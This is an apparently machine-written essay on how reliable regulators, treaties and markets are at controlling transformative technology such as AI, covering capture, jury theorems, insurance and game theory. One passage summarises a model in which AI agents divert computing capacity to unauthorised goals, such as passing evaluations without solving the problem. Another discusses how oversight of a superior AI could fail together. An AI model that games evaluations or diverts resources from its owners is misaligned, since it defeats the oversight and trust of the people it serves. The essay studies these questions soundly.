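# Whether Human Institutions Are Reliable Enough to Regulate Transformative Technology

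## What the question asks

Societies control dangerous technologies through institutions. Regulators license aircraft and drugs, treaties restrict nuclear weapons, and some companies write their own safety rules. Economists, political scientists and the people who build new technologies disagree about whether such institutions can also control inventions powerful enough to remake the world or gravely harm it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the question in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it".

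By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was criticizing a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" that now has to deal with fast-growing risks. Congress can take several years to pass a law. In that time, he argued, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields. He granted that governments are often slow for good reason, since they hold grave powers and should not use them in haste. Amodei has a stake in the answer, because his company builds AI and would be subject to the rules. But the question is older than AI and applies to any technology of comparable power.

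An institution is a lasting set of rules, together with the people who apply them, by which a group makes and enforces decisions. Regulators, treaties, legislatures and company safety policies are all institutions. Because an institution includes rules as well as people, it can be more reliable than its officials. For example, requiring a second signature or an outside audit can catch the mistakes of a vain or ignorant official. But even able officials achieve little if the rules give them no power to act.

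A transformative technology is one that could change society as deeply as industrialisation did, or cause harm on a comparable scale. Electricity qualifies because of how much it changed society, and nuclear weapons because of the harm they could do. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, uses a similar definition for AI alone, counting it as transformative if it would bring a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

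Reliability is how often an institution sets an adequate limit in time and keeps to it, without banning what is safe. An institution can meet some of these conditions and fail others. It may adopt a strict rule only after the damage is done, or adopt one in time and drop it as soon as a competitor pulls ahead. The definition counts bans on safe technology as failures because otherwise an institution could qualify as reliable by banning everything.

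### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by allowing something dangerous or by forbidding something safe. Without better information, it can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. A stricter test for new drugs, for example, stops more harmful ones but also delays more useful ones. Amodei worries that dangerous AI models will be released, so he wants binding tests for the most capable ones and a government power to block their release. For medicines that AI may help to discover, he worries that regulation will hold back safe ones, because a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline.

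The United States nearly made a lasting mistake by being too cautious about encryption, the software that keeps messages and payments secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) recounts how the federal government imposed export controls on encryption, proposed guaranteed government access to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later executive decisions undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on the technology.

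People often disagree about which error a given rule would lead to. In November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new AI model could help build its successor. This was part of a plan for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), safety experts said the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and a member of Congress called for an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected from the other side, calling Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea in *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

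### How reliable is enough

Suppose an institution must make a series of decisions about dangerous things, such as whether to allow the release of a risky product, and gets each one right with probability p. If the decisions are independent, the probability of getting all n right is p^n. An institution that is right 99% of the time has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of making 50 decisions without error. At 99.9%, the chance is about 95%. To have a 99% chance of making no errors in 50 decisions, it would need an error rate of about one in 5,000.

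Whether a 61% chance of making no errors is tolerable depends on what happens after a mistake. At 99% reliability, the expected number of errors in 50 decisions is one half, which is a good record if people can repair the damage. Markets recovered from the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, and new curbs on trading followed, including automatic halts. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the case as a model of how to regulate new dangers when they appear. If a single error is irreversible, better rules would come too late, and the figure that matters is the 39% chance of at least one error.

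Most existing institutions developed when mistakes could be fixed. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) observes that systems of government mostly react after harm, which suited an age when one person could do only limited damage. Aviation and medicine are exceptions, since the law forbids new products in those fields until someone has shown they are safe. Schneier doubts that even this is enough once a single breach of the rules can have global effects.

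This calculation gives the chance of making no errors, but many errors do no harm. If one wrong decision in ten led to disaster, an institution that was right 99% of the time would have about a 95% chance of getting through 50 decisions without disaster.

It also assumes that failures are independent, which they seldom are in real institutions. A regulator might have a 99% chance of being sound and deciding every case correctly, and a 1% chance of having a basic flaw and deciding every case wrongly. It would still have a 99% chance of being right in any single case, but its chance of getting 50 in a row right would be 99% instead of 61%. Shared flaws do more damage where society relies on several safeguards at once. Two checks that each miss one danger in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. Amodei sees this problem in proposals to let AI systems police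 one another, since developers across the industry share training methods that may fail together.

The value of p also changes over time. Officials learn from near misses, but a technology may also advance beyond their competence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison to dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can change the odds.

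### The Collingridge dilemma

Even diligent, honest officials find it hard to time regulation well, because a technology's harms are unknown early on, when changing it would be cheap. By the time the harms are plain, firms and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have required useless paperwork and missed the real danger. He had seen the same problem at Anthropic, where items on a fixed list of safety requirements could take up 95% of the effort even though they turned out to matter very little. Anthropic therefore supported laws that require developers to disclose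 their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026, with the risks clearer, Amodei asked for binding rules.

Gathering information first and making binding rules later is a sensible reply to the dilemma, but it works only if the binding rules arrive before the technology is entrenched. According to *Radical Optionality*, a work on AI governance, deep uncertainty makes delay tempting, but delay carries its own risks. Flexible rules have a drawback too. Amodei points out that companies can revise their voluntary frameworks far more easily than a legislature can revise a law. But a company can also drop a promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so a more adaptable institution may be less reliable at keeping to its limits.

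### Four positions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change is slow enough for existing institutions to adapt. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting firms and households to adopt them, and they expect the last two to take decades. Electric motors did not show up in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower where errors can do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In slides on the work, Narayanan says of readiness for catastrophic risks that there is more to do "but we're on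 track".

Amodei replies that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology and that slow adoption would only delay its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledged a more serious difficulty in May 2026, which is that an attacker can do harm without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise. For deliberate misuse they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which requires laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. "We are not great at normal policymaking", they admit, and they blame decades of accumulated veto points in Washington. On this evidence, institutions have time to adapt to AI's economic effects, but there is little sign yet that they are ready for misuse.

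In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. He leaves open whether the urn also holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few malicious people among billions would be enough to destroy civilisation. States today cannot watch every individual, and no authority can compel every state, so Bostrom concludes that only far stronger policing and global governance could make a world with such a technology safe.

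Amodei argues that people with the skill to release a plague have rarely wanted to, because they have usually been educated and disciplined, with much to lose. He fears that AI could break this link between skill and restraint by guiding a novice through each step. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can tighten control of these now. Amodei also argues that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. This is a collective action problem, because each developer or state expects others to carry on even if it holds back, and so does best by carrying on too, though all would gain if all held back.

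Schneier thinks that today's institutions are badly designed and that people could rebuild them. Democracies and markets took their present form in the eighteenth century, when travel was slow and people needed someone to represent them in a distant legislature. They reach decisions through conflict between self-interested parties, which he thinks now benefits small groups at the expense of society as a whole. The rich and powerful also find loopholes in the rules and use their power to keep them open. He mentions, but doesn't endorse, citizens' assemblies chosen by lot and votes that citizens can lend to a proxy. His remedy is weaker than his diagnosis because he sets feasibility aside, calling the talk "blue sky" thinking, and because the people who would have to approve a redesign include those who profit from the loopholes.

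Public choice theory studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own ends, as buyers and sellers do. Sceptics in this tradition see the regulator itself as a danger, because officials may lack the knowledge to decide well and may come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Le Pogam makes this kind of objection to Amodei. As Freedom Bunker reports it, he objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the off switch, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow let those companies shut out rivals. Le Pogam runs a possible rival, and his charge is not quite fair to Amodei's wider plan, since Amodei's June proposal limits the power to block a model to four named risks and asks for safeguards against political favouritism. A public choice economist would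 doubt that such safeguards would hold. But sceptics who prefer no regulator must also believe that competition will make companies careful enough, and they need evidence for that too.

Bostrom and the public choice sceptics could both be right, which would be the worst case. An authority able to stop every would-be mass killer would also be able to oppress everyone else, and Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-aided terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Narayanan and Kapoor's position avoids this dilemma only if society can withstand the first harms from a new technology and recover.

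### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can look up p for an institution that faces an unprecedented technology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a sound estimate of a probability needs either a run of similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have, and that AI risk offers neither, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Economists can use theory and mathematical models to work out when a rule would hold or collapse under given assumptions about what people want, but they can't use the models to check those assumptions. Laboratory experimenters can watch real people choose and can isolate causes, though their subjects play for small sums and governments face much higher stakes. Statisticians who study regulators and treaties can estimate how far a rule changed behaviour, but mostly for familiar hazards whose damage could be repaired. Historians of nuclear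 weapons and dangerous pathogens study stakes closer to those of transformative technology, but they have few cases, all from a world that survived. Evidence about motives such as greed and vanity helps explain why people break limits, but not how well rules can restrain them. The conduct of AI companies and their regulators is the most direct evidence about AI, but the record is only a few years long. Pollsters can find out whom the public trusts and what experts expect, though either group may be wrong.

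## Theory of government: ignorance, self-interest and capture

To limit a dangerous technology well, a government has to judge the danger correctly, and the people who run it have to want to act on that judgement. Economists and political theorists have found reasons to doubt that either condition holds, and most of these reasons predate every technology now in dispute.

### Group judgement

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting groups, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability p of being right and that the votes are independent, so one voter being right doesn't make the others more or less likely to be right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being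 right rises towards certainty if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

If three voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.55³, or 16.6%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%). With 101 voters, the chance of at least 51 correct votes is about 84%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near each voter's chance of being right, so a small individual advantage makes the majority of a large group much more likely to be right. A small disadvantage has the opposite effect, so if each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

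Real votes are seldom independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because voters who never speak to one another may still rely on the same witness or reason with the same concepts. Suppose everyone sees the same evidence, which is sound three times in four and misleading otherwise. Each voter is right 60% of the time when it is sound and 40% when it is misleading, which averages 55%. A majority of 101 such voters is right only about 74% of the time. No electorate of any size can do better than 75%, because a huge group will almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

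The same limit applies to a regulator's expert panel. If twenty scientists all read the same misleading safety tests from a developer, they provide little more protection than one scientist would. A second, independent set of tests would help more than another twenty scientists.

Some people judge better than others, which raises the question of whether a competent few should decide. An expert who is right 80% of the time would do better alone than on a committee with two people who are each right 55% of the time, because the committee's majority would be right only about 70% of the time. But a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time would beat the expert. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are more competent but rejects rule by them, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and those left out could fairly object.

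The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether an engineered virus can spread between people. How much risk to accept for the sake of a cure depends partly on values, and critics of jury theorems doubt that values can be correct or incorrect. The theorem therefore gives more support to group decisions about how great a danger is than to those about how much danger to tolerate.

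Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why voters may know very little. Someone who researches cars gets the car they choose, but a voter who spends time studying a policy changes the result only if their one vote is decisive. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to the voter and the chance of a decisive vote is one in 10 million, studying it is worth a hundredth of a cent. Economists call the resulting lack of knowledge rational ignorance.

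Ignorance alone need not ruin an election. If 99% of a million voters chose at random, their votes would typically split nearly evenly, with a margin within about 1,000, and the informed 10,000 would decide the outcome. The economist Bryan Caplan denies that voters' errors are random. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared the views of economists with those of the American public and concluded that the public systematically underrates the benefits of markets and foreign trade. A voter suffers no consequence at the ballot box for a false belief that feels good, so Caplan expects people to indulge in it. On such questions p, the probability that a voter is right, is below one half, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

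The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends rule by the many in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. Citizens who differ in outlook can pool their information in discussion, and when they vote, their remaining errors partly cancel out. She also objects to Caplan's use of economists' opinions as the measure of truth.

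Landemore's argument fits a citizens' assembly or a legislature better than a mass electorate, most of whose members never deliberate. When people share their sources in discussion, they also come to share the errors in those sources. A new technology has few sources of information. When nearly everything that voters, legislators and officials know about a product comes from the companies that make it, their different outlooks can't make up for the narrow range of evidence.

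### Self-interest and capture

Suppose the public and its officials do judge correctly, and a proposed rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. That is a net gain of $1 billion, because the savings total $2 billion and the costs $1 billion. But each firm has reason to spend up to $100 million to defeat the rule, while a $20 saving would not make up for an afternoon spent learning about it. Ten firms can also organise far more easily than 100 million strangers, as Mancur Olson argued in his work on group size. So only the firms lobby, and the rule fails even though it would have made the country richer.

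George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) extended this logic to regulation in general. It proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits that industry, whereas most economists then assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. In Stigler's account, a political party provides regulation in exchange for the votes and money it needs. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, each will fund an opponent. The many people who lose a little from each favour won't reward the legislator for refusing, because few of them ever learn of it.

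Stigler thought that nearly every industry wants the state to keep out new competitors. He argued that American oil refiners preferred import limits to a cash subsidy because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. The limits cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The official reason was national defence, but a tariff would have served defence more cheaply and brought the Treasury some revenue. Interstate trucking shows the same preference for keeping out competitors. The number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although freight grew enormously and thousands of new firms applied for licences.

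Railways used safety and road rules against truckers. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads could not explain the difference. Stigler found that states set looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer and so less threatened by trucks, and where roads were better.

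Stigler's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. When he tested whether large and urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he wrote that the results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of his article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", but also credits it with shaping general theories of regulation for two decades. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers treat it as the phrase's source.

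Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, explained in 1976 why an industry rarely gets everything it wants. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and buyers purchase 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist would charge $50 and earn $2,500. If a regulator cut the price to $49, profit would fall by $1, while buyers would gain $50.50. Even a regulator who cared much more about the firm than about its customers would make that cut. One who gave a dollar of profit twice the weight of a dollar to buyers would set the price at about $33. In Peltzman's model, the degree of capture depends on how much political weight each side carries.

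A rule that protects the public can also favour some firms over others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs so much that large, established companies can bear it far better than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. Lobbying doesn't always favour large firms. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output. A rule that favours large companies may therefore reflect the fixed cost of compliance rather than any intent to favour them.

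Gordon Tullock observed in 1967 that the contest for favours is itself wasteful. Economists later called this rent-seeking, meaning spending resources to win a privilege instead of producing something. If ten firms compete for a licence worth $100 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending, each spends $9 million when all choose their best reply to the others (V(n − 1)/n² for a prize V and n firms). Together they use up $90 million competing for the licence. Tullock also noticed that companies seem to spend far less on lobbying than the favours at stake are worth, which fits this model badly.

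Regulations often have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after two groups that benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Bootleggers could offer politicians money to vote for the ban, and the politicians could defend their votes on the Baptists' moral grounds.

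We can learn little from Yandle's pattern about whether a rule is good, since a sound safety rule may also enrich somebody. The rule's details are better evidence. Bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol but not on drinking it, just as refiners wanted quotas when a tariff would have served defence. One way to test Le Pogam's charge that AI rules shut out rivals is to check whether a rule binds small firms with low-risk products or applies only above some level of risk.

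### How far capture can be prevented

Within a decade of Stigler's article, Congress had lifted the controls on entry into the airline and trucking industries that he had used as leading examples, over the protests of many of the firms they protected. If industries simply got the rules they wanted, those controls should have survived. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, connect this deregulation to growing criticism of government's expansion in the 1970s.

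Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, offered part of an explanation in 1983. In his model, pressure groups compete, and a policy's supporters have less influence the more wasteful the policy is. In the example of the ten firms, blocking the rule costs the public $2 for every $1 it saves the firms. The more the public loses for each dollar the firms gain, the more reason it has to push back, so the most wasteful favours are the hardest to keep. But the public has to know about the loss before it can push back. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that a politician or campaigner may draw attention to it, because exposing an industry can build a career. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety, which helped bring about a federal law in 1966, is the standard example.

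When a technology could kill many people, each member of the public has more than $20 at stake. If a life is valued at $10 million, about the figure American agencies use, a rule that cut everyone's risk of death by one in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 to each person. More people would then take notice, but each would still get the same protection if others did the campaigning, so higher stakes reduce the imbalance between the firms and the public without removing it. Wilson's mechanism also tends to need a scandal or an accident to arouse the public, so it helps little if the first accident is a catastrophe.

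In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often from the mere fact that an industry benefited. They ask scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and brought about the change. Carpenter had shown in 2004 that a drug regulator might approve established companies' products faster simply because it knew those companies better. If so, the advantage Peltzman saw for large drug firms could arise even at an honest agency.

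Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it. Abolishing the agency makes sense only for strong capture. For weak capture they prefer repairs, such as bringing in outside experts and giving consumers a voice in the agency's decisions. Their standard of proof is fair to regulators but hard to meet for a new technology, because it requires knowing what the public interest was. It may also miss influence that leaves no evidence of intent. Carvão and colleagues note that capture can happen without corruption, through the industry's greater expertise or through officials who move between agencies and firms.

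Designers of constitutions expected self-interest long before public choice theory. David Hume advised them in the 1740s to suppose every man a knave, with no aim but private gain. He didn't believe everyone was a knave, but he thought rules that work for knaves will also work when better people hold office. James Madison applied the idea in the *Federalist Papers* (1787–88), a defence of the proposed American constitution. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have both the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He also hoped that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one to dominate, which is close to Becker's point about competing groups.

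Stigler reached the same conclusion. Critics had long blamed the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways, but he thought preaching to the commissioners was useless. He argued that reformers could get a different commission only by changing its political support and rewarding its members for something other than their services to the carriers.

Madison's method blocks sound rules as well as unsound ones. Suppose a rule needs the consent of four bodies, each of which approves a sound rule 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, an unsound rule passes only about 0.16% of the time, but a sound rule passes only 41% of the time. If any three of the four are enough, a sound rule passes 82% of the time and an unsound one just under 3%. Checks are therefore compatible with timely action, as long as no single body can block a rule. The veto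 points that Narayanan and Kapoor blame for American paralysis resemble the requirement that all four bodies consent, which suits a country that worries more about passing bad laws than about failing to pass good ones.

### Government compared with its real alternatives

None of this shows that a society would be safer without regulators. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach to policy, in which an economist finds that a real market falls short of an ideal and concludes that government should step in. Kenneth Arrow had shown ways in which a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz conceded that ideal government intervention might help, but said Arrow had given no reason to think actual intervention would.

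*Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021) explains that Demsetz recommended comparing real institutions with each other. He warned against assuming that an untried arrangement would be better, that improvements involve no trade-offs, or that people could be different from what they are. His test applies to sceptics of regulation as well as its supporters. Showing that regulators are ignorant and self-interested only compares them with an ideal, so a sceptic still has to name a real alternative that would do better.

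The most modest alternative is to rely on existing law. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson argues that tort, contract and ordinary criminal law can govern AI as they governed earlier inventions. He describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then pass laws that protect established firms. He argues that legislators can't gather the scattered, changing knowledge that detailed rules require, and that agencies then find the rules too cumbersome to update. Judges need to predict less because they apply general principles to one case at a time.

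Dickinson argues that changes to the law should be rare, modest and general. His argument is persuasive for fraud, defamation and other harms that a court can remedy afterwards. It is much weaker for a harm so large that no defendant could pay for it, because courts in tort cases mostly act after the injury. His historical examples are also all technologies that societies survived, so they can't show that the next one will leave time for case law to develop.

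Market discipline might restrain a technology without any court. Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines the idea in a mathematical model written at the Bank for International Settlements. Firms hand computing capacity to an AI agent, which can use it for productive work or divert some of it to a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity up to the point at which

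m × (marginal profit from useful work) = (marginal score from diversion).

Here m = 1 − q + ρq is the share of profits the owners expect to keep given the risk of a disaster, where q is the probability of the disaster and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it. With a 10% chance of losing half of output, m is 0.95.

In this model, price changes discourage diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable and gives the agents a reason to return to it. But shared danger encourages diversion. As the agents' total diversion increases, q rises and m falls. A disaster does not affect an agent's score on the unauthorised task, so useful work becomes less attractive as the danger grows. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. In the version with one industry,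 investors may also build too much AI capacity, because each treats the shared danger as unaffected by their own investment.

Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to put into the equations, and their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger. He calls the exercise exploratory, and it is weak evidence because the values come from the kind of system whose conduct is in question. The finding that prices limit private losses better than shared ones is more reliable. The model also shows that an ideal planner could improve on the one-industry market, but this is the form of argument Demsetz rejected, and it does not show that a real regulator would do better. In a two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, so a real regulator would have to know which industry would benefit.

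Liability and insurance could make firms bear more of the risk they create. But a company can't lose more than it owns, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and its maker is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger.

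In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) asks when insurers can close such a gap. Insurance by itself makes firms less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers can overcome this if they inspect the firms they cover, charge risky ones more, pay for safety research and refuse cover to firms that ignore safety standards. They have done so in some industries, but in others they have set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. Trout expects regulation by insurance to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since a firm's customers put less pressure on it to avoid those.

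Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement for developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophe with a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, so that each has a stake in how careful the others are. He would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. His proposal does better than most on Demsetz's test because he starts from insurers' actual failures. But he concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless policymakers require it, so the plan still depends on government, whose burden it was meant to reduce. An insurer also has limited capital, and insurance cannot compensate anyone if a disaster leaves no survivors.

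A more radical answer to human ignorance and greed would be to give some decisions to a machine that has neither. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) considers an AI far more capable than any human institution. A constitution gives it a limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties, and human institutions could override it and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement against six requirements that theorists commonly set for unelected authorities.

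Rost finds that it fails four of them for reasons no particular version could escape:

- **Legitimacy:** citizens could not follow the reasons for its decisions.
- **Freedom from domination:** it could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never chose to.
- **Limited scope:** legislatures impressed by its success would keep handing it new tasks.
- **Resilience:** everyone would depend on a single system that might fail.

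He thinks better design, such as several AI systems that check one another, might solve the problems of scope and resilience. The other two problems would need new political theory. He thinks technical progress might help with the remaining requirements, accountability and the power to correct or shut down the system.

His comparison with central banks is more informative than the count of failures. Legislators know less than the central banker they oversee, but they can see whether inflation met its target, question the banker and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With a vastly superior AI, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance. Landemore's argument for many minds does not easily solve this problem because, as Rost notes, it concerns people who think in broadly the same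 way.

One objection is that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a machine ruler. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they produce mixed results for existing institutions too. Demsetz's objection is harder to answer, because Rost rejects any proposal that fails even one of six requirements, yet admits that existing institutions don't perfectly satisfy all six either. The fair comparison is between the machine and the fallible people it would replace. For now, the outcome of that comparison also depends on who would build the machine, since a company or government with the motives that public choice theorists describe would train it and write its mandate.

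### Who checks the regulators

Le Pogam's complaint that plans to regulate AI leave officials unchecked has some merit. Regulators share the biases they are supposed to correct, as Cass Sunstein argued in 1990, and may overreact to a vivid danger while neglecting a less vivid one. Dickinson adds that officials enforce laws selectively, and uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, as his case study. Congress passed it in broad terms in 1986. The Supreme Court did limit the law, but not until 35 years later, when it ruled in 2021 that people don't break it merely by misusing data they have permission to see.

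Part of the complaint applies to every arrangement, because executives, insurers and judges also have interests and blind spots, and no one can hold an unregulated developer accountable for damage beyond its assets. Institutions can also check one another, so oversight doesn't require an endless chain of overseers. Courts can overturn an agency's decisions, legislators can cut its budget, and firms can appeal. A regulator is also less dangerous if the law gives it a short list of powers, makes it publish its reasons and lets its mandate expire unless the legislature renews it. Amodei's list of four named risks is a limit of this kind.

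Expertise is harder to secure, yet a court or legislature can check an agency only if it can tell a sound technical decision from a bad one. Rost expects checks to fail together wherever a technology's capabilities grow faster than its overseers' ability to understand it, not only in the case of superintelligence. If the agency, the court and the legislature all learn about a technology from the company that sells it, their errors will be correlated, like those of voters who read the same misleading report. A public laboratory with its own staff and computers would give them a second source of information, but the firms with the most to lose from its findings would have the strongest reason to lobby over its annual budget.

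## Theory of collective action: when agreements hold

Courts and police can enforce a national regulator's fine against a company, but no authority can compel a sovereign state to keep a treaty. Competing companies that promise one another to slow down may also lack an enforceable contract. Agreements among such parties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by keeping them. Game theorists have worked out when that is possible.

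### The prisoner's dilemma and public goods

Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to hold back from a dangerous technology. Holding back costs a country 5, in lost profit or military strength, and it makes every country, including itself, safer by an amount worth 2. One country's payoff then depends on its own choice and on how many others hold back:

| | No others hold back | One other does | Two others do | All nine others do |
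|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds back | −3 | −1 | 1 | 15 |
| It carries on | 0 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

The country gets 3 more by carrying on, whatever the others do, because it saves 5 and loses only 2 in safety. All ten reason this way, so all carry on and get 0, though each would get 15 if all held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess.

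The safety in this example is a public good, because nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's benefit does not reduce what the others receive. Each country therefore has a reason to free ride, which means benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding gets worse as groups grow. If a shared benefit worth 100 costs 20 to provide, each member of a group of three gets about 33 and would gain even by paying the whole cost alone. In a group of 100, each member gets 1, so nobody would pay. Olson concluded that large groups provide too little of a shared benefit unless someone coerces the members, as states do with taxes, or offers contributors a reward that others can't have, as trade unions do with benefits for members. *Societal causes of, and responses to, ocean acidification* applies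 the argument to carbon dioxide emissions, where governments usually have to use some coercion because the people responsible are numerous, scattered and mostly strangers to one another.

Half a dozen companies developing an advanced technology are a small group by Olson's standard. Being few in number helps firms lobby against a rule, but it could also help these companies agree on restraint.

### Repetition

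Countries and companies can escape the dilemma because they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the ten countries adopt a strategy called Grim, in which each holds back until somebody cheats, and after that none ever holds back again. A country that cheats gets 18 in the first round and 0 in every later round, while a country that keeps the agreement gets 15 each time. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before it, keeping the agreement is worth 150 in all (15/0.1), compared with 18 for cheating. Keeping it would still be better for a country that cared only a fifth as much about each round as about the one before.

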